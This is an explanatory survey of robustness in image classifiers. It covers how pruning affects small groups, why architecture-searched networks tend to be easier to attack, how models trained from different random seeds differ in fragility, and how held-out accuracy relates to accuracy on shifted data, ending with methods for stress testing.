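At the end of training, the loss tends to be steeper for small groups than for large ones. Training stops when the average gradient over all images is close to zero, but the groups' gradients can cancel out without each being close to zero. If two groups make up 90% and 10% of the images and have average gradients g₁ and g₂, then 0.9 g₁ + 0.1 g₂ = 0, so the smaller group's gradient is nine times as large as the larger group's. The weights are then at a good point for the majority, but changing them in the wrong direction quickly raises the minority's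 loss.

The curvature of the loss depends partly on the network's confidence. For a two-class task, one term in the bound on curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the first class. This term is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A group with many images near the boundary between classes can therefore have a sharply curved loss, and a small change to the weights can flip the network's predictions for many of those images.

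Tran and colleagues tested this account by training ResNet-18 to classify faces in UTKFace by ethnicity. The largest group, labelled "White", made up 42% of the images. Pruning barely changed its accuracy, which rose at high sparsity. The smallest group, labelled "Others", made up 7%. It started with lower accuracy and a larger gradient norm, and its accuracy fell drastically under pruning. The groups here are also the classes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being a rare class from that of being a rare group within a class.

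The inequality gives only an upper limit on the damage, and it is less reliable for large changes such as removing 90% of the weights. It did lead Tran and colleagues to a remedy. During training, they penalized differences between groups in gradient length and in distance from the decision boundary, which removed much of the unequal effect of pruning. The penalty requires group labels for the training images and must be applied before the network is compressed, so a developer who plans to prune has to decide early which groups to protect and then retest the compressed model on them.

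## Does automated architecture search produce more fragile models?

On small images, networks found by automated search tend to be easier to attack than hand-designed networks of similar accuracy. Researchers dispute the cause, and there is much less evidence on whether searched networks also fail more often on ordinary images.

### How a search designs a network

The simplest kind of search trains many candidate networks and keeps the best, which takes enormous computing power. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) cites two earlier searches that took 2,000 and 3,150 GPU days (a GPU day is one graphics processor running for one day). The paper's method, also called DARTS, took about four, and many later searches build on it.

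DARTS designs a cell (a small block of layers) and stacks copies of it to make the network. Most searches of this type do the same to keep the problem manageable, according to *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026). A DARTS cell takes the outputs of the two cells before it as inputs and computes four intermediate feature maps, which it joins to form its output. Each intermediate map can draw on both inputs and on every earlier intermediate map, which gives 14 possible connections. For each connection, the search has eight candidate operations: four kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling, a skip connection (which passes its input on unchanged) and "zero" (no connection). DARTS designs one cell that keeps the size of the feature maps and another that halves it, which allows about 10<sup>18</sup> different networks.

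During the search, each connection runs all eight operations and outputs a weighted average of their results:

$$\bar o(x)=\sum_{o\in O}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'\in O}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\,o(x)$$

Here x is the incoming feature map, O is the set of candidate operations, and α_o is an adjustable score for operation o. The fraction is the softmax function, which also turns attention scores into weights. All scores start at zero, so each operation begins with a weight of one eighth. If the skip connection's score rises to 1 and the others stay at 0, its weight rises to about 28%. Because the weights change smoothly with the scores, gradient descent can adjust the layout the same way it adjusts a network's filters.

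The search has two nested objectives:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{val}\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w} L_{train}(w,\alpha)$$

For any set of scores α, the inner problem is to find the filter weights w that best fit the training images. The outer problem is to find the scores whose trained network has the lowest average loss on validation images. Liu and colleagues used half of CIFAR-10's training images for validation. When they instead fitted scores and filters alternately on all the images together, the resulting network had a test error of 4.16%, worse than the 3.29% for the best of 24 random designs.

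At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the two strongest operations leading into each intermediate map and deletes the rest, leaving 8 of the 112 weighted operations in a cell. It then discards the filter weights and trains the finished network from scratch. The test error on CIFAR-10 was 2.76%, about half a point lower than with random designs.

### Judging candidates early

Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training the network to the end after every change to the scores. DARTS takes a single training step of size ξ and treats the result as if it were fully trained:

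$$w^*(\alpha)\approx w-\xi\,\nabla_w L_{train}(w,\alpha)$$

*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) explains that the candidates also share their filters, because they are all parts of one large search network. No design gets filters trained for it alone until the search is over.

The search network is also smaller than the final one, with 8 cells instead of 20, and trains for 50 passes through the data instead of 600. The last step then replaces each mixture with a few single operations, so a skip connection with a weight of 28% may become the only operation on its connection. *HERCULES*, a survey of architecture search (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), reports that the search network's validation performance often predicts the final network's poorly. Overfitting and too many skip connections are common explanations.

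### Ten search methods against seven hand-designed networks

*On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) compared networks from ten search methods, one of them random selection, with seven hand-designed networks, including ResNet, DenseNet and VGG. All 17 were trained with the same settings. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was similar, at 96.7% to 97.2% for the searched networks and 95.1% to 96.8% for the hand-designed ones. On 60 ImageNet classes shrunk to 32×32 pixels, the searched networks were usually more accurate.

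The researchers then attacked 1,000 test images with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes an image in many small steps, each in the direction that most helps the attacker, and keeps the total change within a limit. The goal was to make the network predict a particular wrong class. In the easy version, this was the class to which the network had assigned the second-highest probability, and in the hard version, the lowest. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against the searched networks over 90% of the time in the easy version and over 75% in the hard one.

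The hand-designed networks were more robust at every perturbation limit, though the gap shrank as the limit grew and the attack approached 100% success on all the networks. The searched networks also did worse against an attacker who couldn't see their weights and had to estimate the gradient from their outputs.

Pang and colleagues also argue that the searched networks share their errors. More than 300 of the 1,000 images led to successful attacks on seven of the ten searched networks, while fewer than 10 did so on all seven hand-designed ones. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because attacks had to succeed on every hand-designed network to count, but not on every searched one. High success rates also produce overlap by themselves. If attacks succeed on each of ten networks 75% of the time, independently, they will succeed on exactly seven networks for about 250 of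 1,000 images.

Another of their tests is more relevant to everyday failures. They gave some training images random wrong labels, as a saboteur might, but careless labelling has a similar effect. When they changed 20% of CIFAR-100's labels, the searched networks lost 4 percentage points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones. Real labelling mistakes usually involve similar classes, so the effect in practice may differ.

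### The early-convergence explanation

Pang and colleagues think the cause is that searches judge candidates before they have finished training, which favors networks that learn quickly at the start. They argue that such networks tend to have a smooth loss, whose slope changes only gradually, and gradients that vary little from image to image. These properties help the optimizer, but they also help attackers who use gradients to fool the network.

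Some of their measurements fit this account. Before training, the gradients of the searched networks varied less than a hundredth as much as those of the hand-designed ones. The loss surfaces of two searched networks also looked flatter than those of ResNet and DenseNet.

*Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2019) found that popular search methods tend to pick the widest and shallowest cells available, with many parallel operations and few in a row. *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization* (2020) adds that these cells converge faster than narrow, deep ones but may not generalize better. It also reports that in two of four search spaces, DARTS chose only operations without trainable weights, such as pooling and skip connections, for its main cell.

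Pang and colleagues tested the account by making DARTS's cell deeper, replacing its skip connections with convolutions, or doing both. The table shows how often PGD attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10.

| Version of DARTS | Easy target | Hard target |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 86.7% |
| Deeper cell | 88.3% | 72.7% |
| No skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% |

Both changes helped, but the attack usually worked even when they were combined. They also made the network more sensitive to wrong training labels, and the deeper cell had the larger effect. Pang and colleagues give one result per version, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary between training runs.

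The experiment supports a link between a cell's shape and its vulnerability, but it doesn't show that judging candidates early in training caused the shape. Testing that would require repeating the same search several times and varying only how long the candidates train. Depth alone can't explain the vulnerability either, because the searched cells ranged from two to four operations deep yet were about equally vulnerable on CIFAR-10.

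### Simple attacks and strong ones

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, had earlier found that the answer depends on the attack. They used both PGD and a simpler attack called FGSM, which changes the image x in one step:

$$x_{adv}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The attack moves every color value up or down by ε, whichever increases the loss L for the correct label y. No value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. None of the networks had adversarial training. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10.

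| Network | Design | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack | Accuracy under ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | By hand | 93.48% | 52.43% | 24.27% |
| DenseNet-169 | By hand | 94.74% | 53.53% | 26.21% |
| VGG-16 | By hand | 94.07% | 52.42% | 20.03% |
| DARTS | Searched | 97.03% | 58.53% | 7.09% |
| PC-DARTS | Searched | 97.05% | 60.55% | 9.84% |
| NSGA-Net | Searched | 96.94% | 66.08% | 11.10% |

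A developer who tested only with the one-step attack would conclude that the searched networks were more robust. CIFAR-100 showed the same reversal.

Going from one large attack step to ten small ones lowered accuracy by about 28 more points for ResNet-18 and 51 more for DARTS. If the loss were close to a straight slope around each image, one large step would lower accuracy nearly as much as ten small ones. The bigger drop for DARTS therefore suggests that the loss around an image bends more in the searched network, which is some evidence against the idea that searched networks have a smooth loss.

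The two studies agree about strong attacks on CIFAR-10, where Pang and colleagues made the fairer comparison. Devaguptapu and colleagues used published models or trained each network until it reached its published accuracy, so training methods differed. Their ResNet-18 was 93.48% accurate. Pang and colleagues trained their ResNet the same way as the searched networks, and it reached 96.6%. Effects of training can be mistaken for effects of architecture, as the comparison of ResNet-50 with DeiT-S showed.

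The evidence is mixed on larger datasets. Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that hand-designed networks are more robust than searched ones on ImageNet under every attack, which holds for the best hand-designed network, DenseNet-169, but not for the average. Under the one-step attack, the correct label was among the top five answers 46% of the time for the five hand-designed networks and 55% for the six searched ones. Under the ten-step attack, the hand-designed networks averaged 5.2% and the searched ones 4.3%. EfficientNet-B4, an enlarged version of a searched network, reached 17.0% under the ten-step attack, compared with 10.5% for DenseNet-169.

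Devaguptapu and colleagues tested whether the available building blocks were at fault by picking cells at random from DARTS's search space and training them in the usual way. Over four runs, these networks averaged 14.47% accuracy under the ten-step attack, twice that of DARTS, although their clean accuracy was 1.5 points lower. Combining several small random networks raised accuracy under attack to 21.68%. The researchers conclude that the selection method is at fault, since the same search space contains more robust designs.

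The random cells show that choosing cells for accuracy made the models more fragile. But they closed less than half of the gap between DARTS and ResNet-18, and results varied a lot from one random network to the next. The building blocks or the training may account for the rest of the gap.

### Every network in a search space

Comparisons of about a dozen well-known networks depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, avoided this problem by testing a whole search space, NAS-Bench-201. Its cell has six connections with five candidate operations each, which gives 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct architectures. All the networks had the same training recipe, with no protection against attacks or corruptions beyond ordinary flipping and cropping.

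Jung and colleagues ran four attacks at several strengths. To separate the effect of layout from that of size, they compared the 408 networks with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, which all have the same number of parameters. Average accuracy under attack ranged from 20% to 41%. Random variation in training may have widened this range a little, but it is unlikely to explain a twofold difference.

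Most of the 20 most robust networks in this group had their two convolutions in a row, and none had a convolution leading straight from the cell's input to its output. This agrees with the DARTS experiment, where depth also helped. Skip connections looked less harmful here, since a direct skip from input to output didn't seem to reduce robustness as long as the cell also had stacked convolutions.

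Jung and colleagues also measured, across the full set of networks, how much small changes in the image alter each network's output and how sharply its loss curves. Other researchers had proposed that low values of both indicate robustness, and some searches favor a smooth loss for this reason. Both measures predicted the networks' robustness ranking well under weak attacks but not under strong ones. So a smooth loss seems to help against small perturbations, contrary to what Pang and colleagues suggest. Their account could still hold if the loss of searched networks is smooth but steep, because the damage from a small change depends on the slope as well as the curvature.

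#### What one objective leaves out

Jung and colleagues also tested every network on a version of CIFAR-10 with the 15 common corruptions of ImageNet-C. They ranked the networks by accuracy under each corruption and compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they show no overall tendency to agree or disagree. The rankings were mostly uncorrelated.

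This is a problem for any search with a single objective. If the rankings were independent, the network with the highest clean accuracy would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>15</sup>) of being in the worst tenth for at least one of the 15 corruptions. The true chance is lower because some of the rankings agree. Using average accuracy over all 15 corruptions as the objective wouldn't solve the problem, since good results on blurred images can offset bad results in fog.

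The dataset also shows how much robustness is lost when a search optimizes for accuracy. Jung and colleagues ran several search methods 100 times each, with up to 300 candidates per run. The table shows results for local search, the best-performing method, which makes small changes to a design and keeps those that help. Perturbations were limited to 1 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The top row gives the best score any network reached in each column.

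| | Clean images | One-step attack | 40-step attack | Adaptive 100-step attack | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available | 94.68% | 69.24% | 58.85% | 54.02% | 58.55% |
| Search for clean accuracy | 94.65% | 63.95% | 41.17% | 18.74% | 56.90% |
| Search for accuracy under one-step attack | 93.86% | 69.10% | 48.27% | 23.18% | 56.57% |

The search for clean accuracy found nearly the most accurate network in the space, but under the strongest attack that network scored 35 points below the best available. On corrupted images, it scored less than 2 points below the best on average. Searching for accuracy under the one-step attack closed only a small part of that 35-point gap.

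### Searches in 2026

*NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) reports a more severe case of the same problem. A search guided by the one-step attack produced a network that kept 47.88% of its correct answers under that attack but only 0.13% under a 20-step one. The paper also reports that small changes to a design affected accuracy under attack less predictably than they affected clean accuracy. If this holds generally, a network's clean accuracy is a poor guide to how similar networks will behave under attack.

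Some recent searches use a language model to propose candidate architectures. *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (King and Leleu, 2026) tests a search in which the model reads the results so far, updates a list of design rules and writes new networks. The task was to recognize handwritten digits on a simulated optical chip, which computes with light and makes small physical errors. With GPT-4.1, the search tried 203 different designs and reached 97.00% accuracy under the worst hardware noise. Without a language model, it tried only 26 and reached 92.46%. The much smaller GPT-4.1 nano gave no improvement over searching without a language model. Current models are far stronger, so these results probably understate what such a search can do.

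Even with a better source of ideas, a search can still go wrong if it scores candidates badly. Many searches save time by scoring candidates with formulas that require no training. King and Leleu checked 13 of these formulas on 200 networks from NAS-Bench-201. On ideal hardware, most of the scores rose with accuracy. Under the worst hardware noise, nearly all of them fell as accuracy rose, so a search that relied on them would have tended to pick less accurate networks. This happened because the scores favored convolutions, which the noise ruined.

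The best networks for the optical chip were wide and shallow because the chip's errors build up from layer to layer, but wide and shallow cells appeared to be more vulnerable to adversarial attack. A layout can therefore be robust to one kind of disturbance and fragile under another.

Some low-power chips store a network's weights as electrical conductances, which drift over time. Gambella and colleagues cite a case in which accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.75% to 10%, the level of guessing, within 1,000 seconds. An architecture search that tests models only under fixed, noise-free conditions would miss this failure.

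### From small images to deployed systems

Most of these results come from images 32 pixels wide. Five of the six searches for attack-resistant networks that Gambella and colleagues tabulate ran on CIFAR-10. A traffic camera's images contain many objects at different sizes and positions, and a traffic-camera system usually needs a detector instead of a classifier. The ImageNet results above give little reason to expect the gap between searched and hand-designed networks to stay the same on larger images.

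Accuracy under attack is also a poor guide to natural failures. In NAS-Bench-201, searching for clean accuracy sacrificed a lot of accuracy under attack but little on corrupted images. A searched network that is easy to attack may therefore handle rain or blur about as well as its competitors. The low correlation between corruptions is more relevant to deployed systems, because it shows that networks with similar accuracy can have different weaknesses even without an attack.

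None of these comparisons measured performance on slices such as small pedestrians or women in hats. The NAS-Bench-201 dataset does record which classes each network confused under each attack and corruption, so researchers could use it to check whether searching for overall accuracy tends to lower accuracy on particular classes. Someone could also deliberately plant a weakness by running a search that rewards designs for failing on a chosen kind of input.

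A search can't remove a flaw that all its candidates share. All DARTS networks have padded stride-2 layers at fixed points, and the padding of their 3×3 filters is uneven on images 32 pixels wide. If uneven padding or aliasing creates a blind spot, choosing a different cell may reduce it, but none of the search's options corrects the cause.

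## Why does a good test score not reveal the weakness?

Some networks in NAS-Bench-201 had similar accuracy but different weaknesses, which is not very surprising because their layouts differed. But two networks that differ only in their random seed can also have the same held-out accuracy and fail on different inputs.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out accuracy. This is a problem when the models behave differently in use, as they often do.

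D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts depend almost entirely on the growth rate, β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.4 and D is 5. Both settings fit the early data equally well, although each patient infects three others in the first case and two in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two settings that fit the early data equally well but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which setting the fitting routine returned depended on where the routine started.

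A ResNet-50 has millions of parameters, and training can set them in different ways that work about equally well on clear photographs. One network might recognize a bus mostly by its outline, and another by its rows of windows. Both would do well on clear photographs, but only the first would still recognize the bus when pixelation blurs the windows together.

### Misleading cues in the training data

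Underspecification differs from the case where a misleading cue helps a network fit the training data. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink. When ink is correlated with cancer in both the training and test images, a network that ignores it scores lower on the test images. Every well-trained network should therefore learn the cue and fail in much the same way on unmarked skin.

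With underspecification, a network that works in the new setting can score just as well on the held-out images as one that fails there, but nothing in the training procedure favors it. Retraining with several seeds helps distinguish this problem from a fault caused by the data or the design. If every copy has the same fault, the data or the design is probably the cause. If only some copies have it, the training procedure does not determine that behavior.

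### Fifty copies of ResNet-50

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 models on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. They also took one BiT model, an enlarged ResNet pretrained on a much larger image collection, and fine-tuned it 30 times. They tested all the models on the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in brackets, in percentage points.

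| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on clean ones. Sampling noise can't explain this. If each model had an independent 19.7% chance of getting each of the 50,000 images right, the standard deviation of their accuracy would be √(0.197 × 0.803 / 50,000), or about 0.18 percentage points. Pretraining on more images made the BiT models far more accurate on every test, but their accuracy on the contrast test varied more than that of the ResNet-50 models.

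A model's ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted images, since the confidence intervals for the correlations all included zero. ObjectNet was a partial exception, with a rank correlation of 0.47 for BiT. D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether the models' scores varied more than they would if errors fell on models at random. For ResNet-50, the scores varied more than chance would predict on ObjectNet (p = 0.002) but not on ImageNet (p = 0.20). So the small differences in ImageNet accuracy looked like chance, while some models were better than others on ObjectNet.

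### Cameras and skin types

The same researchers tested two medical classifiers, training ten copies of each that differed only in the random starting weights for fine-tuning. One classifier looked for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The copies' AUC scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Smaller samples give noisier scores, and the new camera had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the extra variation was larger than sample size would easily explain (p = 0.007). Two of the copies also gave probabilities that were about equally reliable on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability on the new one.

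The evidence is weaker for the other classifier, which identified skin conditions. Its accuracy seemed to vary more from copy to copy on some skin types than it did overall. To see how much of this was noise, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured the variation again.

| Skin type (Fitzpatrick scale) | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
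| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Sampling noise could easily account for the variation in types II, III and V. The test for type V used only 109 images, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Type IV may show a real difference, but if seeds have no effect, the chance that at least one of four independent tests gives a p-value of 0.03 or lower is still about 11%. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

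### Picking the best of many

Suppose a developer trains 50 ResNet-50 models and keeps the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 50 is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so it scores about 76.1% when the mean is 75.9%. If accuracy on pixelated images is unrelated to ImageNet accuracy, this model will do no better on pixelated images than one picked at random. Its expected accuracy on them is 19.7%, and two standard deviations either way gives a range of roughly 15% to 25%.

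More candidates don't help. Let ρ be the correlation between the two accuracies and m the number of standard deviations by which the best of the candidates is expected to beat the mean. Then

$$\text{expected pixelated accuracy of the winner}=19.7+2.4\,\rho\,m$$

For 1,000 candidates, m is about 3.24, but if ρ is zero, the expected accuracy on pixelated images is still 19.7%. A sample of 50 models can't rule out a weak correlation. If ρ were 0.3, choosing the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy would add an average of 1.6 points on pixelated images with 50 candidates and 2.3 with 1,000, but the standard deviation around those averages would still be about 2.3 points. The larger search probably contains a model that handles pixelation unusually well, but we can't identify it from ImageNet accuracy. Choosing from the original 50 models by pixelated accuracy instead would give a model that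 scores about 25% on pixelated images and lower its ImageNet accuracy by roughly 0.2 points.

Even those 0.2 points may not be a real loss. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and split the test images in half. The networks that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other. Picking the highest-scoring seed therefore raised the test score without making the model noticeably better on new images of the same kind. Jordan found larger real differences between seeds when training was short or when the test images differed in kind from the training images.

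A lucky random seed can look like an improvement in the model. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports a gap of about 0.5 points between the best and worst of 50 seeds on ImageNet, and notes that researchers widely treat a gain of that size as significant.

Selecting seeds for robustness works only if the differences persist on new images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small ResNets to recognize handwritten digits. For each network, they counted how many of 100 test images a program could prove safe from any perturbation below a set limit. The average was 54.3, with a standard deviation of 28.9, although accuracy varied by only 0.057 points. Accuracies were close partly because they stopped training each network once it reached 99.4%. Networks that did well on half of the digit images nearly always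 did well on the other half. In a similar test on images of frost on Mars, however, the correlation between halves was as low as 0.31.

Candidates in a real search differ in more than their random seeds. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,000 vision transformers from three search spaces. Within a space, the best and worst designs differed in held-out accuracy by 1.39 points on average. On images that differed from the training set, the average gap was 3.80 points, and the largest was 11.85. The designs with the best held-out accuracy for their size were generally not the best on these images.

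Some of the test sets were small, so noise probably widened those ranges. The designs also shared weights, as the candidates in a DARTS search do, so they might rank differently if trained separately. Still, the designs that used more numbers to represent each patch tended to handle unfamiliar images better. A search that included this information would have a better basis for choosing a design than one that used held-out accuracy alone.

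### When held-out accuracy is a good guide

However, held-out accuracy can closely predict accuracy on shifted data, meaning data from a different source or with altered images. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted the two accuracies against each other. On many datasets the points lay almost exactly on a rising line. The line's R², the share of the variation it explains, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on a remade ImageNet test set, 0.990 for 790 CIFAR-10 models on images with artificial fog, and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years.

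Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the number of training images moved models along the line but not off it. If that were always so, a developer could choose the model with the best held-out score and expect it to do best on shifted data too.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line appears. Images are points in d dimensions, scattered around a center μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ. A shift multiplies μ by α, moves it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the scatter by γ. For a linear classifier with weights θ,

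$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{held-out accuracy})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

Here Φ⁻¹ rescales accuracy using the bell curve, turning 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. The first term gives the line. The last term depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the direction of the shift. In many dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so this term is usually tiny and the models stay near the line.

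If two classifiers have equal held-out accuracy, the line predicts the same shifted accuracy for both, so any difference between them under the shift comes from their deviations from the line. The line can therefore fit well across very different models but be little help in choosing among models with similar held-out accuracy. Suppose shifted accuracy is held-out accuracy minus 10 points, plus a deviation that varies between models with a standard deviation of 1 point. If held-out accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the line explains 100/101 of the variation in shifted accuracy (R² = 0.99). Among finalists whose held-out accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, it explains 0.01/1.01, or about 1%.

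D'Amour and colleagues found that BiT models beat ResNet-50 models on both clean and pixelated images, but within each group, the better model on clean images wasn't reliably better on pixelated ones. A developer can therefore use held-out accuracy to discard clearly worse models, but needs other tests to choose among the rest.

### Scattered points and falling lines

For some shifts, the linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on shifted data does not hold even across different models. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumors in Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. On images from a hospital missing from the training data, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove this variation. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images,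 the R² of the linear fit fell to 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

Models with higher test accuracy can also do worse on data from a new source. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks on Camelyon17, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher held-out accuracy did slightly worse at the new hospital. The pattern disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and plotted only the versions with ten passes, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They also found the pattern, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

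According to Teney and colleagues, a vertical band of points, with equal held-out accuracy and very different shifted accuracy, indicates underspecification. A falling line indicates that a misleading cue, like the ink on the skin, helps on the training data, so a developer may have to accept lower held-out accuracy to get a model that works elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows how wrong labels can contribute to a falling line. In colored images of digits where color was a misleading cue, the line sloped downward once the networks had fitted the wrong labels in the training set. It sloped upward when training stopped before that point or when the labels were correct.

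Models with higher test scores may also be more accurate on new data overall but less accurate on part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on X-rays from a different source. The correlation between accuracy on the original source and accuracy on the new one was 0.86. But on 55,000 of the 71,433 new X-rays, which the researchers found with a search program, the correlation was −0.60. For wildlife photographs from a new location, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on about 16% of the images.

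The program looks for images that make the correlation as low as possible, so it should be expected to find some. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against flukes by testing the chosen images on models that weren't used to choose them. Randomly chosen images kept the positive correlation, and the most often misclassified images showed only a weak one, so image difficulty alone doesn't explain the effect. The subsets are harder to describe than a slice such as "women wearing hats", though the X-ray subset contained more patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

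In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. The correlations alone support a milder claim, that models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on those images. The rising lines may also be partly due to the choice of test data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks leave out the changes in misleading cues that would break the upward trend.

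### Several shifts at once

Most of these studies change one thing at a time, whereas a camera in a new city may face different weather, vehicles and backgrounds at once. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data, using over 100,000 models. In most of the pairs, they controlled which image attributes went together. In a set of simple shapes, for example, they could make color match shape in 99% of the training images, make one color rare, or leave a color out of training.

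Combined shifts usually lowered accuracy more than single ones. The main exception was a misleading cue, which lowered accuracy more than a rare attribute and an unseen one together. Adding either of those to the misleading cue caused almost no further loss. Adding up the losses from separate tests is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the effect of a combination. The comparisons between single and combined shifts used mainly two datasets, the simple shapes and celebrity portraits, so the pattern may not hold for street scenes.

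Jeon and colleagues also found that methods that helped with one shift tended to help with others. D'Amour and colleagues found weak correlations between corruptions, but they compared near-identical models, while Jeon and colleagues compared very different methods. A good training method may raise accuracy under many shifts and still leave large differences between the individual models it produces.

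Pretraining had the clearest benefit. It raised ResNet-18's average accuracy from 62.4% to 81.5% on the controlled datasets and from 53.9% to 61.6% on three real datasets of wildlife, satellite and tumor images. Jeon and colleagues also recommend standard data augmentation, but on the real datasets it helped only when combined with pretraining. Without pretraining, the four augmentation methods averaged 51.2%, slightly below the plain ResNet-18.

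## How can a model be tested under conditions known to matter?

Networks with the same held-out accuracy can perform very differently in fog or at a new hospital, so developers need to test them under those conditions. Testing starts with the operating conditions, the stated range of situations in which the system must work.

### From operating conditions to test factors

A requirement such as "detects pedestrians by day and by night in any weather" is too vague to test. A developer can make it testable by splitting it into factors and giving each factor a short list of values. Light, for example, could be daylight, dusk, a lit street at night or an unlit one. For quantities such as the pedestrian's size or the share of the body that is hidden, the values are ranges. Each test condition combines one value from each list, for example a small, half-hidden pedestrian in rain at dusk.

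The object's position in the frame and the camera used are also worth varying in tests. A detector with uneven padding may miss objects at one height in the frame, and whether the padding is even depends on the image size.

Gannamaneni and colleagues described pedestrians by gender, age, skin color, clothing color, blur, occlusion and size, with size split into ten ranges. For a railway model, they added a factor for construction workers, because some images showed workers near the tracks. They drew on a published scheme for describing road users, which they say does not yet cover everything relevant to safety. Testing this way can only reveal weaknesses related to the listed factors, so finding others requires a different kind of search.

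### Three kinds of stress test

A stress test measures a model on inputs chosen to probe a particular behavior. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds: stratified, shifted and contrastive tests.

A stratified test divides an existing test set by one attribute and compares the model's results across the groups. D'Amour and colleagues did this with a skin-condition classifier, comparing its results across skin types. The test needs labels for the attribute but no new images. However, the groups may differ in other ways. If pedestrians in night scenes are mostly farther away, a low score at night may be due to their smaller size in the image rather than the darkness. Comparing pedestrians of similar size in the image would help separate the two effects.

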